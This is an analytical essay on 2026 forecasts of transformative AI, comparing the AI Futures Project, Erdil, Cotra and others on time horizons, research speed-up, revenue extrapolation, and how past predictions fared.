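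Forecasters had mostly expected less. In *Forecasting the Impacts of AI R&D Acceleration* (2025), experts gave a median 20% chance that the growth rate of effective compute would triple by 2029, and people with strong forecasting records gave 8%. Greenblatt had expected AI to speed up progress by a factor of only 1.15 to 1.3 in 2026. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) took METR's report to imply a speed-up of 1.7 from AI alone. Less than three months earlier, the chance of that speed-up by November had been below 4% in even the fastest version of the AI Futures Project's model. If METR is right, the model underestimated the speed-up even though it was built to include feedback.

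The steeper slope on METR's chart, about 29 AECI points a year, could change the projection a lot. If five points corresponded to one doubling of the time horizon, as they roughly did on the ECI when it came out, horizons would double about every two months and reach a work year in 13 months instead of 22. Public models haven't improved that fast. Kinniment and colleagues still found a doubling time of 3.6 months in November. The conversion may not hold for Anthropic's index, or the gains may be concentrated in models the company hasn't released.

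*When AI Builds AI*, from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, found no consensus among experts on whether automating AI research would speed up progress or end in a plateau. It warned that new data may not resolve the disagreement, because people with different assumptions about how research works will interpret the same data differently. The slope of the ECI through 2027 is still a useful test. A straight line at the new rate would favour nostalgebraist's explanation, and a slope that keeps rising without faster growth in compute would favour METR's.

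## How the disagreement changes forecasts of transformative AI

Forecasters who disagree about the trend in agency use different methods to arrive at a date. Their dates also differ because they are forecasting different things.

### What the dates refer to

The AI Futures Project, Erdil and Barnett have used at least five milestones.

| Milestone | Definition |
|---|---|
| Automated coder | The leading AI company would rather fire its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding |
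| Superhuman AI researcher | A company would rather have only AI researchers than a team of the world's best human researchers without AI |
| Top-expert-dominating AI | AI is better than top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks |
| Full automation of remote work | AI can do all the jobs that people can do remotely |
| Fast growth | The economy grows by more than 5% a year |

The choice of milestone can affect a forecast more than any evidence about AI. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026) cites a survey of AI researchers whose median forecast was 2047 for machines that outperform people at every task, but 2116 for the full automation of labour. Full automation also requires employers to adopt the machines, but it is hard to believe that the researchers expected adoption to take 69 years. Even for a single milestone,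 different wordings moved the estimates by 10 to 15 years. Cotra points out in *Six milestones for AI automation* (2026) that when people expect powerful AI within a few years, changing the definition can easily double or triple their median estimate of the time remaining.

### From a time horizon to an automated coder

In the AI Futures Project's model, the forecaster first chooses the time horizon an automated coder would need. The model estimates how much effective compute a developer would need to reach that horizon, then simulates how effective compute grows as developers add chips and staff and as AI speeds up research. The forecast is the date when effective compute reaches the required amount. Forecasters enter a range for each uncertain number, so running the model many times gives a spread of dates.

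The AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (April 2026) shows how much forecasts depend on their inputs. Kokotajlo lowered his estimate of the current doubling time for time horizons from 5.5 months to 4. He also cut the 80% time horizon he thought an automated coder would need, from three working years to one, because Claude Opus 4.6 had impressed him so much.

Suppose the 80% horizon starts at one hour. Reaching three working years, or 6,000 hours, takes 12.6 doublings, which is 69 months at the old rate. Reaching one working year takes 11 doublings, or 44 months at the new rate. Lowering the requirement from three years to one accounts for six to nine of the 25 months saved, and METR's data don't determine what the requirement should be. The full model also allows doublings to get shorter. Kokotajlo's median forecast for an automated coder in that model moved about a year and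 a half earlier, from late 2029 to mid-2028.

By August the forecasters were dissatisfied with this method. Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) acknowledged in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* that nobody knows what time horizon corresponds to an automated coder, or whether any finite one does. The forecast dates also depend heavily on how strongly the growth of time horizons will accelerate, which people disagree about.

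### Coding speed-up and revenue

Their preferred alternative is coding speed-up, the factor by which AI makes a company's software engineers faster. A factor of 1 means no help, so they extend the trend in the excess over 1. If the speed-up is now u, an automated coder corresponds to a speed-up of U, and the excess doubles every d months, the wait in months is

t = d × log₂((U − 1) / (u − 1)).

Kokotajlo's median estimates were u = 2, U = 20 and d = 5. The excess has to grow from 1 to 19, which takes 4.2 doublings, or 21 months. The table shows what happens when one estimate changes and the other two stay the same.

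| Assumption changed | Date of an automated coder |
|---|---|
| None | May 2028 |
| An automated coder needs a speed-up of 32 | September 2028 |
| The excess doubles every 3.5 months | November 2027 |
| The speed-up is already 4 | September 2027 |
| The speed-up is only 1.2 | May 2029 |
| The speed-up is only 1.04 | April 2030 |

The required level hardly affects the forecast, which is the method's great advantage over time horizons. The current speed-up matters much more, and nobody knows it well. The figure of 4 is the average answer in an April 2026 survey of Anthropic's staff, who may overestimate how much AI helps them. The figures of 1.04 and 1.2 come from a study by METR, which thinks they are biased downwards because people who expected AI to be useful were less willing to take part.

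The third method uses revenue. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* reports that the leading AI company's annual revenue has risen tenfold for every 15 points on the ECI. The forecasters extended this relation until revenue reached a level they thought plausible for a company that has just built an automated coder. They assumed slower growth than in the past because revenue also depends on other things, such as how much computing power a company sets aside for customers.

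Kokotajlo got nearly the same date from all three methods, which made him somewhat more confident. But he had chosen the inputs to all three, and the forecasters admit they may have unconsciously leaned towards numbers that confirmed their views. The agreement is therefore much weaker evidence than agreement between three independent measurements would be.

### Erdil's calculations without a trend in agency

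When Erdil wrote *The case for multi-decade AI timelines* in April 2025, he knew of no benchmark that measured how close AI was to doing all remote work. His median estimate was that AI would reach that point in about 20 years, and he gave a 30% chance of it happening within 10.

He thought revenue was the most reliable trend available. Labour receives about 60% of income in the United States, and jobs that people can do from home account for 46% of wages, or about $7.4 trillion a year. He scaled this up to the whole world, allowing for fewer such jobs elsewhere, and estimated that AI able to do all remote work would earn about $20 trillion a year. He compared this with the revenue of Nvidia, the main maker of AI chips, which would reach $20 trillion in seven or eight years if extrapolated exponentially. But since early 2023 Nvidia's revenue had risen by a roughly constant amount each quarter,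 and at that pace the same increase would take centuries.

Erdil thought the most likely path lay between the two, with the growth rate falling by about 30% each time revenue doubled. He had in mind the internet companies, whose combined revenue doubled every year in the 1990s but has doubled at most twice since 2000, after inflation. He also wrote that any slowdown would put the date decades away, which is too strong. If revenue starts at $100 billion and first doubles in a year, it needs 7.6 doublings to reach $20 trillion.

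| Fall in growth rate with each doubling | Years to $20 trillion |
|---|---|
| None | 8 |
| 10% | 11 |
| 20% | 18 |
| 30% | 33 |

A mild slowdown therefore still gives a date in the 2030s. The wait reaches Erdil's 20 years only if the growth rate falls by more than 20% with each doubling.

In his second calculation, Erdil estimated when the world would have enough chips to run that many AI workers. Computers are billions of times faster than people at arithmetic and about a thousand times faster at translation, but less than ten times faster at researching a question online. He inferred that their advantage shrinks as tasks demand more agency. He therefore assumed that AI would at first need at least as much computing power as the brains of the people it replaced.

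If chip prices kept falling at their usual rate, $10 trillion a year would buy about 10²⁶ operations a second in 20 years, ten times Erdil's estimate for all human brains combined. At the end of 2024, Nvidia's data-centre chips could together do about 4 × 10²¹. Erdil conceded that companies might first use AI in place of their most productive workers, which would make each chip worth more. But he pointed out that AI revenue per chip had hardly grown since ChatGPT's release, even though models had become far better.

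### Whether ignorance of a trend implies a late date

Neither calculation measures agency, so neither shows how much computing power it takes to learn it. Erdil answered Barnett with the broad prior drawn from the brain and from evolution. A simplified version with invented numbers shows how such a prior produces a median. Suppose that in 2025 the computing power needed was equally likely to lie anywhere within a certain number of orders of magnitude (factors of ten) above the largest training runs, and that developers cover three orders of magnitude by 2030 and one more every three years after that.

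| Width of the range | Chance of success by 2030 | Median |
|---|---|---|
| 10 orders of magnitude | 30% | 2036 |
| 20 orders of magnitude | 15% | 2051 |
| 40 orders of magnitude | 7.5% | 2081 |

The forecaster has no trend in agency in any of the three rows, yet the median moves by 45 years. A late median therefore depends on believing that the problem may be enormous, because not knowing the rate of progress isn't enough to produce one. The range of 20 orders of magnitude happens to give the same 15% that Erdil gave for AI matching the brain by the end of the decade. In every row, success is more likely in the five years to 2030 than in any later five years, as Erdil said of his own forecast.

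Uncertainty also gives no assurance that transformative AI will come late. Wiblin (2026), in *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2026?*, quotes Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher who works on AI governance for the US government. Writing in a personal capacity, Christiano said that there were no longer strong quantitative signs against an early arrival, and that forecasters were "flying blind". He considered existing trends consistent with transformative AI in one to four years. *The tables have turned on AI sceptics*, a 2026 essay, adds that assuming the trends will break is hardly the conservative position.

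Models now play unfamiliar games about as well as people and complete a growing share of freelance projects. These results don't give a date for transformative AI, but they are less likely if learning agency takes 20 more orders of magnitude than if it takes two. They also make it harder for Erdil to argue, as he reasonably could have in March 2025, that a trend in benchmark scores is weak evidence about agency and so shouldn't narrow the prior much.

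### Whether agency matters more than automated research

The premise that agency and common sense matter more than automated research also needs testing. If AI could take over its own development while still being poor at ordinary work, the improved systems might quickly acquire the missing abilities. Slow progress at everyday tasks would then have been a misleading basis for forecasts.

People on both sides have treated agency as the main missing ability. In Filan's interview *Eli Lifland on AI 2027*, Lifland recalled that Kokotajlo had expected AGI in about 2027 partly because AI already seemed very good at everything except long-horizon agency, and developers mainly had to train it for that. Lifland and Erdil also largely agreed about benchmark scores. According to Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?*, their crucial disagreement was over how much people can infer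 from such scores about progress towards human-level AI.

Erdil had already argued that research takes as much agency as other work. In his essay he added that experiments would become the bottleneck, partly because many important software improvements work only at large scale, so small tests can't reveal them. He called these arguments "not very strong". He still gave only about a 10% chance that, within a decade, algorithmic progress would run ten times faster for at least a few months while the world's stock of computing power no more than doubled.

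Wiblin gives an example that supports Erdil's argument about bottlenecks. An AI researcher told him that some tasks that took a year during a doctorate a decade ago now take an afternoon, thanks to better shared code. Yet the field hasn't sped up as much, presumably because the remaining problems are harder and experiments still need chips.

The evidence on whether AI can do the messier parts of research is mixed. Anthropic looked at cases in which its researchers believed they had taken a wrong turn, and Claude Mythos suggested a better direction in 64% of them. Where the researchers thought they had chosen well, the AI did better only 20% of the time. Other AI models judged both comparisons. Halstead cites preliminary results from P-Zero Research in which Claude Opus 5 matched expert humans in research taste, the skill of choosing which experiments to run, though the tasks had checkable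 answers.

The premise is strongest for milestones that require the whole economy to change. Narayanan (2026) takes self-improving AI seriously, but argues in *What will be left for us to work on?* that nothing a company achieves in the laboratory will suddenly put everyone out of work. Top-expert-dominating AI doesn't require anyone outside the laboratory to adopt it, so automated research could matter far more for that milestone than Erdil allowed. METR's finding that AI is probably already speeding up Anthropic's research is evidence against Erdil here, though it doesn't show that the speed-up will reinforce itself.

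### How the forecasts moved in 2026

The table gives median dates where the forecasters published them and probabilities otherwise. Since August, the AI Futures Project has assumed in its forecasts that development goes as fast as is technically feasible, with no deliberate slowdown.

| Milestone and forecaster | Start of 2026 | April | August | November |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Automated coder, Kokotajlo | Late 2029 | Mid-2028 | November 2027 | |
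| Automated coder, Lifland | Early 2032 | Mid-2030 | January 2030 | |
| Superhuman AI researcher, Kokotajlo | | | 50% before 2029 | Likely in 2027 |
| Superhuman AI researcher, Lifland | | | | Likely in 2027 |
| Top-expert-dominating AI, whole team | | | | 35–65% before 2028 |

Kokotajlo was much more certain than Lifland about when an automated coder would arrive, which their August medians do not show. Kokotajlo gave a 10% chance that it would arrive after April 2030, while Lifland gave a 10% chance that it would arrive after October 2070. Lifland had added time for mistakes in the model and for a possible shortage of training data.

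Most of the change in November came from METR's assessment of Anthropic. Lifland and colleagues responded by using several methods to forecast the arrival of a superhuman AI researcher.

| Method | Date of a superhuman AI researcher |
|---|---|
| Extend recent progress in research taste | July or September 2027 |
| Extend the share of Anthropic's research tasks that AI does | Late 2027 |
| Extend the speed-up that staff report | Mid-2028 |
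| Run the full model, keeping only simulations that match METR's estimate | February 2027 |

The first three don't assume that AI will speed up progress any further, and two of them still give dates in 2027. The February date is the least trustworthy. Very few of the model's simulations had reached METR's estimate by November, so keeping only those also keeps whatever unusual assumptions produced them. If METR's estimate is too high, or if Anthropic merely caught up with its rivals, this method will exaggerate the error. When the forecasters also required simulations to match a smaller speed-up in May, the predicted date moved later.

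In *Quickly, There's No Time*, Mowshowitz (2026) agreed with the direction of the change but put the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 somewhat below 50%. He thought many people were reacting to evidence they should have taken seriously months earlier.

Greenblatt also shortened his forecast, over a longer period. In August 2025 he wrote that fully automating AI research before 2028 would probably take a breakthrough that broke the existing trend. By spring 2026 he expected full automation sooner. He explained for Redwood Research that useful AI is evidence that later milestones are near and also helps developers reach them faster. Wiblin shortened his own estimate for AGI by about a year in the first half of 2026, but he still saw a real chance that AGI would take until the mid-2030s.

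Erdil gave his latest forecasts in a conversation with Kokotajlo, *AI researchers debate what we should do next*, which the podcaster Patel (2026) published on 27 November. Erdil, who now works at Google DeepMind, gave 2040 as his median for full automation. His 2025 essay gave a median of about 2045 for remote work, which may be a different milestone. But full automation presumably includes remote work, and if so, his median for remote work is now 2040 at the latest.

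Erdil and Kokotajlo each estimated the chance that AI will be more competent than any human expert before 2029. Erdil said about 20%, and Kokotajlo said more than 50%. Erdil attributed most of the difference to their views on whether AI could keep improving its own software with a roughly fixed supply of chips.

The dispute was no longer mainly about agency. Erdil predicted that in 2027 robots would be able to fold laundry at about human speed and AI would be able to beat any video game on Steam, the largest online shop for computer games. In 2025 he had said that competence at unfamiliar games would change his mind more than any other evidence.

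Barnett's latest figure appears to be his March 2025 estimate for growth above 5%, which *Summary of Epoch's AI timelines podcast* converts to 2035–2040. Cotra doesn't seem to have published a new median for fully remote jobs since 2023, but she has scored her shorter-term predictions.

### The record so far

None of the long-range forecasts has reached its target date, so the record covers only a year or two of progress. *AI 2027* is the easiest to grade because it gave so many numbers. Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues (2025) explained in a note added to it that 2027 was the year they thought most likely, and that their medians were somewhat later.

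Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026), in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, compared the scenario with what happened.

| | Scenario | Actual |
|---|---|---|
| Best score on SWE-bench Verified, mid-2025 | 85% | 74.5% |
| Leading company's annualised revenue, 2025 | $18 billion | About $20 billion |
| Leading company worth $500 billion | June 2025 | By October 2025 |

The forecasters judged that, overall, progress had gone at about 65% of the predicted pace. They revised this to about 75% in July 2026 and to a range of 70% to 90% in August. The score depends a good deal on how it is calculated. Averaging individual predictions instead of categories would have given 75% from the start. Time horizons grew at 104% of the pace predicted by a central run of the forecasters' model, but at 66% of the pace shown on their published graph, which contained an error.

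Some measures have also moved relative to the predicted pace. According to a discussion on the blog Second Thoughts, company valuations were graded at 44% of that pace in February but were back on trend a few months later. AI's speed-up of research was behind schedule in the first grading, but it is now five months ahead if METR is right about Anthropic.

Erdil's errors, by contrast, were underestimates. When he wrote his essay, he had already admitted underestimating progress in mathematics and the growth of AI companies' revenue. He underestimated demand again in the essay, where he saw no reason to expect a dramatic rise in revenue per chip and thought it might even fall by 2030. Wiblin reports that the cost of renting an Nvidia H100, a chip from 2022, instead rose by 50% between December 2025 and mid-2026, although the world's supply of computing power was tripling every year. Rent isn't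 the same as revenue, but the increase shows that customers had found more valuable uses for the same chip.

Cotra also underestimated AI progress. In January 2026 she made ten predictions for the year, giving five about an 80% chance and five about 20%, which implied that about five would come true by December. When she scored them in mid-August on her blog, Planned Obsolescence (2026), AI had clearly achieved two, finishing a Pokémon game and solving the hardest problem in that year's International Mathematical Olympiad. It had probably achieved a third, making a simple visual novel, and she thought it had met a fourth in spirit by producing publishable mathematics. She concluded that milestones were arriving 30% to 50% faster than she had expected.

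Her errors were uneven, however, with mathematics far ahead of her predictions and logistics roughly on track. She couldn't tell whether an agent could organise a child's birthday party for 20 guests, and she was sure that none could organise a wedding for 100, because it would lack the reliability and judgement. This gives some support to Erdil's view that everyday agency improves more slowly than mathematics, but not to the view that everyday agency improves more slowly than a careful forecaster expects.

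### One starting point, two beliefs about messy work

Wiblin considers the gap between clean and messy work one of the biggest open questions in forecasting, and couldn't tell whether it was growing or shrinking. One of his examples is a Stockholm café that an AI agent manages for Andon Labs. The agent hired two baristas and arranged the electricity supply, but it also ordered 120 eggs for a kitchen that can't cook them. After two months, $2,000 of the original $18,000 was left. No agent could have run the café a few years earlier, but a single case can't show how fast agents are improving.

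The answer's effect on forecasts can be calculated from the 50% time horizon of 2.2 hours that OpenAI's data imply for its researchers' tasks in October 2026. If the horizon on tidy tasks keeps doubling every 3.6 months, and a share f of each doubling carries over to messy work, then the horizon on messy work doubles every 3.6/f months.

| Tasks that take a person | All progress carries over (f = 1) | A third carries over (f = 1/3) |
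|---|---|---|
| A week (40 hours) | January 2028 | July 2030 |
| A month (167 hours) | August 2028 | May 2032 |
| A year (2,000 hours) | September 2029 | August 2035 |

Two people who accept the same measurements and the same trend can therefore disagree by six years about when AI will complete year-long tasks. At the rate in OpenAI's own data, one doubling every five months, AI would reach such tasks in November 2030. These dates are for succeeding half the time, and transformative AI would need higher reliability and time for firms to adopt it. The dates also assume a steady pace of progress, so automated research could make the dates in both columns earlier.

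By October 2027, the time horizon on messy work should be about 22 hours if all progress carries over, and just under five hours if only a third does. OpenAI's data should be able to show which forecast is closer if its researchers keep giving agents similar work.
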